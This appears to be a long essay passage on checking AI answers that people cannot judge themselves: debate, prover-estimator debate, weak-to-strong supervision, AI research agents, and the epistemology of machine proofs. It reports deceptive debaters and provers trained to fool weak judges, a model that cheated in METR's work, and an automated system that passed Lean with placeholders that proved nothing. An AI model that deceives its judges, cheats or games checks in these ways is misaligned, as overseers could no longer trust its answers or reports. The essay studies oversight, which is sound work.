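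Most arguments don't divide so neatly. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how the same narrowing might work when one system writes a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function gives the wrong result for a certain input. The author defends the function by tracing it step by step. The reviewer disputes one step, claiming that the shared library it uses doesn't behave as the author says. The author cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version. A person can quickly look up the version without reading the rest of the program.

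If both debaters played perfectly, a fast judge could use debate to settle any problem in PSPACE, as a verifier can with an interactive proof. The judge doesn't need to ask random questions, because each debater looks for lies in the other's argument. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) studies how little of a debate the judge has to inspect.

Human judges are less reliable than this theory assumes. Irving and colleagues worried that people tend to accept arguments for what they already believe, so a judge might accept a plausible false answer even after hearing a good refutation. A debate about a proof thousands of pages long could also narrow to a single step that involves concepts the judge has never encountered.

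### Experiments with judges who know less

Irving and colleagues first tried debate on pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that saw only six pixels of each picture. When those pixels were chosen at random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. In the debates, two programs saw the whole picture and took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The judge sided with the honest program on 88.9% of the pictures. Part of the gain presumably came from the judge having only two digits to choose between, although the dishonest program could use whichever wrong digit worked best. When the dishonest program didn't have to name its digit in advance, the honest program won only 74.4% of the time.

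In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had pairs of language models debate questions about long stories that the judges hadn't read. Each model defended one of two answers and could quote the story, and a program showed the judge which quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. When weaker language models were the judges, their accuracy rose from 48% without a debate to 76% with one.

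These debaters had an advantage because they had read the story, not because they reasoned better than the judge. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested both situations the same year, using weak models to judge stronger ones on reading, mathematics, programming and logic. On every kind of task, judges were more accurate after a debate than after a single model argued for an answer that might be wrong. Judges also did better with debate than alone when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but the results were mixed when both had the same information. This is discouraging because a superhuman system's advantage over its judge would often be better reasoning rather than extra information.

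*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) finds that models persuade better when they argue for what they already believe. This should favour the truth when a model's beliefs are true, but it could do harm when they are false.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

The debate about primes works only if the second system can tell which half of the range the first is lying about. Suppose a dishonest system claims that RSA-2048, a particular 617-digit number, is prime. Tests show that it isn't, but nobody knows its factors. The system splits its claim into two parts, that the number has no prime factor up to some limit and that it has none between that limit and its square root. One of these must be false, but an honest opponent can't tell which. If it could always tell, it could keep halving the range until it found a factor.

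Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and trace it to experiments Beth Barnes reported in 2020, in which people debated physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal mistake that an equally expert opponent couldn't find. The opponent could only say that some step must be wrong. But a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is correct, and the judge may not be able to tell which argument has the mistake.

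The reply by Brown-Cohen and colleagues is a different game, prover–estimator debate:

1. The prover breaks the disputed claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives each smaller claim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks one and says whether its probability is too high, too low or right.
4. The debate continues with that claim. In each round the judge checks whether the estimator's new probabilities fit its earlier ones, and at the end the judge decides the last small claim directly.

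The estimator doesn't have to find the flaw. If a program has many bugs that neither side can locate, the estimator can give low probabilities to the claims that the program's parts work. The prover then has to say which probability is wrong and in which direction, and it can only guess without knowing where the bugs are. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest estimator can therefore win on average against a dishonest prover while using a similar amount of computation.

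The drawback is that some correct arguments also fail. Suppose an argument needs all twenty of its steps. An estimator can give each step a 95% chance of being right, which sounds reasonable. But if mistakes in different steps are independent, the whole argument has only a 36% chance of being right. An honest prover can be sure of winning only with a stable argument, which is one whose conclusion doesn't depend on small changes in these probabilities. An argument from many independent pieces of evidence can be stable if the conclusion needs only most of them to hold.

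Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) also explained the method in a post, *Prover-Estimator Debate*, and Barnes replied there. She admired the mathematics but didn't think the method solved her original examples. As she read it, the stability condition excluded every argument in which errors can accumulate, including any proof that needs all its steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have since changed the definition of stability because the main theorem in their first version had a mistake, which three of the co-authors found and fixed. It is still not known whether most true answers have stable arguments.

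The guarantee also assumes that the two systems have similar knowledge and computing power. Irving accepts that a much stronger prover could use arguments that the estimator has no defence against.

Irving also thinks that the experiments since 2018 have been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments. Barnes wants future experiments to test whether judges reach the right answer very reliably, rather than whether debate beats an alternative by a significant margin. The human judges in Khan's experiment were wrong about one time in eight, so they would fall well short of that standard.

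### Training for readable answers, and weak supervisors

An answer is easier to judge if its reasoning is clear, but training a model only to be right can make its reasoning harder to follow. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI found this in 2024 using school mathematics problems, and tried to fix it with prover–verifier training. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct. A larger model learns to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and sometimes has to write wrong ones that fool it. Repeated rounds make the verifier harder to fool, so a correct solution has to be clear enough for a small model to follow.

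As training went on, people with limited time also became better at checking the honest solutions but worse at spotting mistakes in the deceptive ones. The method therefore makes a helpful model's answers easier to check, but makes a deceptive model's answers more convincing.

The idea behind weak-to-strong generalisation is that a supervisor may not need to judge every answer correctly. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI used a weak model to stand in for human supervisors. They trained the weak model on correct answers, then trained a much stronger model on the weak model's answers, including its mistakes. For comparison, they also trained the strong model on correct answers. For example, if the weak model scores 60% and the strong model scores 90% after training on correct answers, a score of 75% after training on the weak model's answers means that the weak supervision has recovered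 half of the gap.

Burns and colleagues found that strong models usually outperformed the weaker models that supervised them. GPT-4 performed almost as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks when it was supervised by a GPT-2-level model and trained with a method that reinforced GPT-4's own confident answers. The strong model probably already had most of the relevant knowledge, so the supervision mainly had to specify the task. The approach worked much less well for predicting which chatbot replies people would prefer.

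A very capable model could learn to predict what its human supervisors wrongly believe, and training on their judgments would then reward it for repeating their errors. Weak models are poor substitutes for people in testing this, because their mistakes may be harder for a stronger model to imitate than human ones.

In 2026, Wen and colleagues used AI agents to improve weak-to-strong training and reported that the agents outperformed human researchers in a limited comparison. The agents could track their progress because the strong model was scored automatically. That scoring requires knowing the correct answers, so it cannot be done for questions that nobody can answer.

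### Research papers graded by the people who asked the question

AI agents seem to do much worse at research that has no automatic score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a table of data no longer resembles the data that a model learned from. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and further credit for computing. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

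They rejected both papers, giving the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the one on tables 1. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, without human help apart from fixes to the software they ran on. Their first ideas were sensible and resembled the ones the authors had started with. But the agents dropped promising ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The agent working on personas had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours exploring three methods, but settled on one after five hours. The agent working on tables tried several signals, found none that worked, and wrote a paper arguing that none existed. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this inference "a huge leap".

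Kirgis and colleagues found no evidence that the agents hid or misrepresented experiments to make their papers look better. The agents reported their failures honestly and still produced bad research, whereas METR's difficulty was with a model that cheated.

The agents also had AI reviewers, which noticed many of the same faults as the experts. In about fifteen rounds, the agents' own reviewing program never recommended acceptance. But it usually gave a "weak reject" to papers that the experts rejected outright, and it listed the fatal problems among many minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims. Both agents gave too much weight to the most lenient outside reviewing tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts. Since both papers were bad, the experiment can't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

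Kirgis and colleagues repeated the task on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw similar failures. This makes it less likely that one model or program caused the failures, but two research questions are still a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. The researchers who designed the study acknowledge that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. They couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, and a better model than those they tested might do well on the same questions.

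The study suggests that expert judgment helps in weighing faults. The AI reviewers could find them, but someone who had spent months on the question knew which ones ruined the paper. Ordinary peer reviewers often lack this knowledge. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers in 2014 and 2021, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

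Careful expert checking is also becoming harder to get. In *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research*, Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026) counted 47,127 entries in the mathematics lists of the preprint server arXiv from January to August 2026, 33.5% more than in the same months of 2025. They infer that AI contributed to the rise, and they identify verification as one of the main constraints on research. The number of people able to check such work has presumably grown much more slowly.

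The graders in the study by Kirgis and colleagues were so confident partly because they had already worked out their own answers. A problem that no person has solved would have no such graders.

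## Whether an answer that nobody understands can be known and trusted

People who can't judge an answer themselves may still have good reasons to believe it. A program may have checked it, or the system that produced it may have a long record of being right. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether such a belief counts as knowledge. Many mathematicians worry instead that an answer nobody understands may be worth little even if it's certainly true.

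### Tymoczko's argument about the four colour theorem

The American philosopher Thomas Tymoczko started the debate three years after Appel and Haken's computer proof, in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979). His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A mathematical proof has to be surveyable, which means that a competent person can read through it and follow it as a whole.
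2. Nobody can survey the proof of the four colour theorem, because a computer did part of it and that part is too long to check by hand.
3. Mathematicians accept the theorem anyway.
4. Their reason for accepting the computer's part is evidence that the machine and its program work properly, and this evidence comes from experience.
5. So mathematicians have changed what they mean by a proof, and have let a kind of experiment into mathematics.

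Tymoczko accepted the theorem but thought people knew it in a new way, more as physicists know things than as Euclid did. To illustrate this, he imagined Martian mathematicians who revere a genius called Simon. Simon at first publishes ordinary proofs, but later announces results whose proofs are too long for anyone else to follow. The other Martians come to accept "Simon says" as a step in an argument. Tymoczko thought an appeal to a computer has the same form, although people have better evidence that computers are reliable.

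Paul Teller (1980), in *Computer Proof*, rejected the first premise. He argued that a chain of valid steps is a proof whether or not anyone can follow it, and that people need to survey it only to find out whether it is one. On his view, computers have given mathematicians a new way to check proofs without changing what a proof is. Teller seems right about the word "proof", but Tymoczko could reply that the grounds for believing the theorem still include facts about electronics.

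In *The Four-Color Theorem and Mathematical Proof*, Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker (1980) replied that mathematics had relied on experience long before it used computers. Anyone who relies on a calculation assumes that the method is sound, that the instructions express it correctly, that the person or machine followed them, and that the reported result is the one obtained. The last two are ordinary facts about the world, and they matter just as much when a person calculates on paper. The Flyspeck project supports their view, since the most serious error it found in the proof of the Kepler conjecture was in a part written by people.

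Tyler Burge (1998), in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds*, argued that a person can learn a theorem from a computer and know it *a priori*, meaning with a justification that doesn't depend on observation. In his view, people are entitled to accept a statement they understand when it is presented to them as true, unless they have a reason to doubt it. The person has to see the screen to read the theorem, but seeing the screen isn't evidence for it.

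Burge's entitlement no longer holds when there are good reasons for doubt, and there are many with language models, because they state false theorems as fluently as true ones. His argument gives more reason to trust a proof that Lean has checked than a model's unsupported assertion. Detlefsen and Luker's reply seems the strongest of the three. It implies that long calculations by hand and by machine differ only in degree, so our trust in each should depend on how likely it is to be wrong.

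### Opaque processes with good records

Paul Humphreys (2009), in *The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person doesn't know all the steps that bear on whether its result is justified. The process is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. A weather simulation with 10¹⁸ steps is essentially opaque to humans because nobody lives long enough to go through them.

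Moradifam separates two kinds of opacity. The four colour proof is opaque because it has too many steps, though each one is clear. A language model is opaque because nobody can readily interpret how it comes to suggest a lemma. This second kind matters less if the model's output can be checked. A mathematician doesn't need to know how Claude found the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, because the check is a page of algebra. A long formal proof is opaque only in the first way, since a few known rules govern every step.

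In *Grounds for Trust* (2018), Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argue that people can be justified in believing the result of an essentially opaque process if the process is reliable. They build on reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. For example, someone who reads a thermometer knows the temperature without knowing why mercury expands. For computer simulations, they list four kinds of evidence of reliability: tests of the program against mathematics and measurements, agreement between different models, the history of similar methods, and the judgment of experts.

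The phrase "usually produces true beliefs" is the weak point, because whether a process does so depends on which cases one counts. KataGo evaluates Go positions reliably in games between professionals, but not when an opponent is building a ring. Anyone who trusts an opaque process needs some idea of when it is unreliable, which is hard to get without understanding at least part of how it works.

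Formal proofs have the same weakness. *Automation Without Understanding* describes two attempts to formalise the refutation of Erdős's unit distance conjecture. In one, an automated system lacked some of the number theory it needed and filled the gap with placeholders that Lean accepted but that proved nothing. In the other, a team completed the formalisation by openly assuming the two deepest results it used. Only people who knew what the missing theorems were supposed to be could tell what either attempt had achieved. So people can more safely rely on an answer they don't understand if some of them understand the method used to check it.

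### Depending on other people

Most of what people know already rests on work they haven't followed. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), John Hardwig discussed a physics paper with 99 authors that measured the lifetime of a kind of particle. None of them had the time or expertise to do the whole experiment, so each relied on the others. Hardwig concluded that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or some things are known only by groups. He thought deferring to experts was often more rational than working things out for oneself.

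Mathematics has its own example in the classification of the finite simple groups. A group describes a set of symmetries, and simple groups are the building blocks of the others, somewhat as primes are for whole numbers. According to the theorem, every finite simple group belongs to one of several known families or is one of 26 exceptions. The original proof runs to more than 10,000 pages across hundreds of articles by about a hundred authors, and few if any people have read all of it. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind cites this case in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) to argue that mathematicians' standards of proof and understanding have changed before and will change again. Moradifam expects mathematicians to treat many AI proofs in the same way, as tools they trust and use but can't follow.

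The comparison is fair up to a point. Each part of the classification once had at least one person who understood it and could answer questions about it, while nobody could yet do this for large parts of the Riemann Hypothesis proof when Alpöge released it. Even so, when Daniel Gorenstein announced in 1983 that the classification was complete, one part had a serious gap. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed it only in 2004, with about 1,200 more pages. If the aim is only to avoid false theorems, a proof that several independent programs have accepted is probably safer than the classification was for those twenty years.

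### The case that understanding is the aim

In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the American mathematician William Thurston argued that the job of mathematicians is to advance human understanding of mathematics. Tao quotes his measure of success, "whether what we do enables people to understand and think more clearly". Thurston thought the controversy over the four colour theorem came mostly from people's desire to understand why the theorem was true, rather than from doubt that it was.

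Early in his career, Thurston proved many theorems about foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers, and within a few years other mathematicians were leaving the field. He heard that some were telling students to avoid it because he was solving all its problems. He thought interesting questions remained, but his papers presented results faster than they explained the thinking behind them, so newcomers found the field hard to enter. In the next field he worked in, he put more effort into sharing his methods, and that field grew. This is one man's account of events with several possible causes, but it's a rare case in which many correct proofs seem to have left a subject with fewer people who understood it.

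Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal made a similar complaint about AI companies in a letter on 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* quotes them calling problem-solving "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. According to the Romanian translation in Digi24's *Cei mai mari 25 de matematicieni ai lumii avertizează asupra amenințării AI*, they argued that famous problems served as landmarks because a solution used to be a clear sign that someone had found new ideas, which other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying. A company that treats the problems as benchmarks can obtain solutions without any of this happening. More than 7,000 people signed the letter within a week.

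Tao, who was one of the 25, had explained the reasoning in more detail in August. Mathematicians want to solve problems, build theories, train students and understand the world. Progress on one of these used to bring progress on the others, so counting solved problems was a reasonable way to measure all of them. He expects this to stop working once companies try to raise the count itself. Proofs, once scarce, will become abundant, and there will be too few people to check, explain and absorb them. Tao also points out that many applications become feasible only after mathematicians have fully digested a theory, and that AI systems learned their mathematics from the digested version.

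*Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) says that the product of mathematical work is human understanding, and that theorems and proofs are the residue. Peter Scholze, one of whose theorems had been checked in Lean by volunteers, also calls human understanding the goal of mathematical research in a statement published by the University of Edinburgh.

People can gain understanding without solving anything. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about eleven. He wrote out the cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125, took the differences between neighbours to get 7, 19, 37 and 61, and repeated this to get 12, 18 and 24, then 6 and 6. He found that repeated differences of *n*th powers always end in a constant row, and that the constant is 1 × 2 × … × *n*. He made no progress on the theorem but says he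 learned a lot.

Nobody has said very exactly what understanding is, which is a difficulty for this side. Mathematicians who try to define it "retreat into poetry", according to an essay in Boston Review. A rough practical test is to ask what people can do with a proof besides believing its conclusion. Someone who understands it can usually explain what each assumption is for, shorten the argument, and derive something new from it. Under this test, understanding comes in degrees and can be observed.

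### What a certified truth is worth before anyone grasps it

Mathematicians have proved many theorems that assume the Riemann Hypothesis is true. If the hypothesis is proved, all of these theorems will hold without that assumption, and the mathematicians who proved them won't need to know how the hypothesis was proved.

Tests for prime numbers are a practical example. In 1976 Gary Miller described a quick calculation that uses a trial number to look for evidence that a number *n* is composite. Eric Bach later showed that if *n* is composite, the calculation will show it for some trial number below 2 × (ln *n*)², provided that the Riemann Hypothesis holds for all Dirichlet L-functions. A number of a hundred digits then requires at most about 106,000 trial numbers, which a computer can check quickly. If none of them shows that *n* is composite, *n* is prime. Alpöge's theorems cover exactly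 these functions, so if they are correct, the test is guaranteed to work, even for a programmer who doesn't understand the proof.

Knowing the answer also tells people where to look. Gowers counted "look for a counterexample" as the first hint towards the unit distance result, and a trustworthy source would have given that hint just by saying the conjecture was false. Knowing the answer can also end a line of work. Mathematicians had worked out many consequences of certain L-functions having Landau–Siegel zeros, which are hypothetical zeros very close to 1. One was that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. After OpenAI claimed in October that no such zeros exist, the number theorist Andrew Granville told Quanta that it was "all moot now".

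Mathematicians don't seem to treat a certified theorem as free to use without assuming it. *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (Xu, 2026) notes Alpöge's announcement but still states its main results as assuming the Riemann Hypothesis. Readers who accept Alpöge's proof can drop the assumption, so nothing is lost. The Clay Mathematics Institute has the harder task of deciding whether verification is enough for a prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, said in *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (Forshaw, 2026) that it hadn't decided.

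So the medallists' claim that solving problems is only a proxy seems too strong, at least for theorems that other work depends on. It's more convincing for isolated conjectures such as the cycle double cover, which mathematicians valued largely for the ideas a proof might bring.

### A machine proof and its re-proof

If people usually come to understand machine proofs within a few months, choosing truth over understanding mostly just delays the understanding. The best-documented case so far began in August 2026, three months before the full proof of the Riemann Hypothesis.

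Alpöge and Furman (2026), in *More than two thirds of the zeta zeros are simple*, presented a proof that Claude found over two interactive sessions, in which a colleague at Anthropic posed the problem and guided the work. The proof shows that at least two thirds of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros lie on the critical line and are simple, meaning they are not repeated. A refinement raises the proportion to 67.25%. The previous record was a little over 40%.

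The proof removes an assumption from an argument that Hugh Montgomery had published in 1973. Suppose there are *N* zeros in some range, with a double zero counted twice. The number of simple zeros is at least

2*N* − (the number of pairs of zeros that coincide),

where each zero also forms a pair with itself. With six simple zeros and two double ones, *N* is 10 and the coinciding pairs number 6 + 4 + 4 = 14, so the formula gives 6. Montgomery couldn't count coinciding pairs directly, but he could use the primes to calculate a weighted total over *all* pairs, in which a coinciding pair has weight 1. That total is about 4*N*/3. If the Riemann Hypothesis is true, none of the other pairs has a negative weight, so there are at most 4*N*/3 coinciding pairs, and at least 2*N*/3 of the zeros are simple.

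This argument can fail if there are zeros off the line, because pairs involving them can have negative weights, and the total may then be smaller than the number of coinciding pairs. Claude got around this by building a table of numbers with about as many rows as there are zeros, and using facts about such tables to limit the effect of off-line zeros.

In *A new proof that more than 2/3 of the zeros* (9 September 2026), Lamzouri calls Claude's argument "technically intricate" and says that its main mechanism isn't immediately transparent. He replaces the whole table with a single inequality. Twice the number of zeros, minus Montgomery's kind of total, never exceeds the number of simple zeros on the line. This holds even when some terms in the total are negative, provided only that every zero off the line has a mirror image on the other side, which mathematicians have known since Riemann.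 The total then comes from a theorem that four mathematicians had already proved.

Lamzouri's version passes the practical test of understanding quite well. It is simpler, it explains why both proofs arrive at 67.25%, and it gives two results that Claude's paper didn't contain. The first is that at least 88.76% of the zeros are simple, on the line, or both. The second is that the share of simple zeros and the share on the line average at least 83.62%, so if either were as low as 67.25%, the other would have to be 100%. Lamzouri thanks several mathematicians for comments and the company Axiom Math for Lean certificates it made afterwards. He doesn't mention using AI to find the proof, though that doesn't prove he didn't.

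Other people built on the result too. *More than 83.69% of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (2026) cites an improvement from 11 August, and *More than 83.9% of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (2026) had raised the main figure to 67.35% by October. In November Xu showed that if the Riemann Hypothesis is true, at least 71.27% of the zeros are simple, meaning not repeated. The hypothesis alone doesn't imply this, because it allows repeated zeros.

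This was a favourable case, however. Alpöge and Furman explain that number theorists had already removed most of the dependence on the Riemann Hypothesis from Montgomery's argument and had identified the one remaining obstacle. Claude supplied a missing part of the argument to people who already knew where it fit. Readers were much less prepared for the November proof of the full hypothesis, and efforts to shorten and explain it were still under way in December.

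### The race to simplify

The same thing happened with OpenAI's claimed proof about Landau–Siegel zeros, except that AI helped simplify it. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported on 5 November that mathematicians were competing to produce the simplest version. Ben Green of Oxford produced a version through conversations with OpenAI's Astra and wrote that he claimed no human originality. Tao called this version "particularly elegant". Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, used AI to reduce the argument to three pages. He said the proof got shorter because he had been trying to rely on more elementary mathematics.

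A three-page proof is surveyable, so a specialist can now follow the whole argument in an afternoon. People may not understand it proportionally better, though, because a machine that shortens a proof may also leave out what made it hard. Bryce Kerr, who wrote another version, says he generally doesn't read AI papers directly. He asks an AI system for the main ideas, tries to fill in the details himself, and asks it questions when he gets stuck. Tao describes learning in much the same way from Jean Bourgain's difficult papers, which he struggled through as a young man until he understood how Bourgain thought.

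Formal checking can also help people understand a proof. Scholze wrote in 2021 that the Lean project had finally shown him why his own proof worked: it turned a hard problem about real numbers into an easier one about whole numbers. But he learned this from the people analysing the argument, not from Lean's confirmation that it was correct. Grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves also had human help, since researchers chose the examples for them.

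### Whether AI proofs have their own style

Some of the difficulty may come from how language models write proofs. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*, a book of geometry and number theory from about 300 BC. The experiment was run three times with Claude Opus 4.6 and once each with Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. For each proposition, the model received the statement and everything Euclid had established by that point. It had to write a proof and list every definition, postulate and earlier proposition the proof used.

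The researchers compared these lists with the references in Thomas Heath's English edition. They measured similarity as the number of references two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. If one proof cites A, B and C and another cites B, C and D, the similarity is 2/4, or 0.5. Different runs of Opus had an average similarity of about 0.68 with one another but only about 0.37 with Heath's text. About 40% of the AI references were to definitions and other starting points, compared with 13% of Heath's. The models tended to build each argument from the foundations where Euclid would cite a recently proved theorem. Their proofs were also longer, averaging 375 to 702 words compared with Heath's 314.

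The final Opus proofs differed from Euclid's mostly in the level of detail. About 68% followed the same path in larger or smaller steps, 5% had identical references, and 27% took a different route. Only 7% of Fable's proofs took a different route but 35% of Astra's did, so the shared style has limits. In the Opus runs, the share of different routes rose from 10% for the propositions with the shortest human proofs to 69% for those with the longest, which is the more interesting result for research mathematics.

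The study has some weaknesses. Heath's text is one way of writing the proofs, and without other human versions nobody can tell whether 0.37 is low. Euclid often doesn't mention the definitions he uses, while the models were told to list everything, which by itself would raise their count of foundations. The study also compares what proofs cite, and a proof with more references could be easier to follow. Still, if models mostly add detail, editing could remove much of what makes their proofs tiresome, though it would not be enough for proofs that take a new route.

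A reader facing such a proof might start from the human argument that most resembles it. *How Far Apart Are Two Proofs?* (Nikolaou, 2026) tests 19 ways of measuring the distance between proofs, partly for this purpose. Comparing the symbols on the page couldn't distinguish a rewritten argument from a new one. Comparing everything the proofs depend on worked better. One test used two proofs that there are infinitely many primes. Euclid's proof multiplies together any finite list of primes, adds 1 and finds a prime factor of the result, which must be missing from the list. For example, 2 and 7 give 15, which has the prime factor 3. Hillel Furstenberg's 1955 proof uses topology and looks very different, but when Nikolaou ran a formal version of it on a list of primes, it produced the same missing prime as Euclid's. A program that could find such hidden resemblances in long AI proofs would help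 people a good deal, but so far the method has been tried only on classical theorems.

### An oracle that is always right and never explains

Suppose that a machine answers any yes-or-no question correctly and says nothing else. Tymoczko's Simon was close to such a machine. It is a useful test because it would give us true answers without any understanding of why they are true.

A strict reliabilist would say that people who believe the oracle know whatever it tells them, since no process could be more reliable. Laurence BonJour's example of a clairvoyant, from *Externalist Theories of Empirical Knowledge* (1980), makes this hard to accept. Norman has a perfectly reliable power to sense where the American president is, but has no evidence that he has it. One day he finds himself believing that the president is in New York. BonJour thought Norman was irrational to believe this, even though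 he was right. On the first day, the oracle's users would likewise have no evidence that it was reliable.

They could improve it by asking questions whose answers they could check. A long run of right answers is the kind of evidence Durán and Formanek ask for, and it would justify a good deal of trust. But people most want to ask questions whose answers they can't check, and the record would be weaker evidence about those, as KataGo's was about unfamiliar positions. The oracle is always right by stipulation, but its users could never know that. Hardwig's account doesn't help them either, because deferring to an expert makes sense when the expert has reasons, and nobody knows whether there are any reasons behind the oracle's answers.

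In mathematics, people could extract a proof from an oracle that answers only yes or no and never explains. They could ask whether a theorem has a proof in Lean of at most a million characters. If the answer was yes, they could ask whether some such proof starts with a character from the first half of the character set, then keep halving the possibilities. With 128 possible characters, seven questions would settle each one. Seven million questions would produce the whole proof, which would take 81 days at one question a second. Lean could then check the proof, so nobody would have to trust the oracle. The lack of explanations is therefore less limiting than it looks, provided the question has a formal statement and a proof of reasonable length.

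Thurston would presumably, and fairly, be unimpressed by a million-character proof in Lean. But the mathematicians who got it from an oracle could also ask whether the theorem still holds without its third assumption, whether it holds in four dimensions, and whether a proof exists that is a tenth as long. Mathematicians learn a lot from questions like these, and they would be choosing the questions themselves. If they kept asking after they had their original answer, they might understand more than they would from a system that gave them a finished proof with a fluent commentary.

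Outside mathematics, there may be no proof to extract from the oracle. If it said that one pension policy was better than another, no series of questions would yield a proof that a program could check. A government could still learn something by asking what would happen if wages fell or people lived longer, but it would have to think of those questions itself and trust each answer without an explanation, as with the first.
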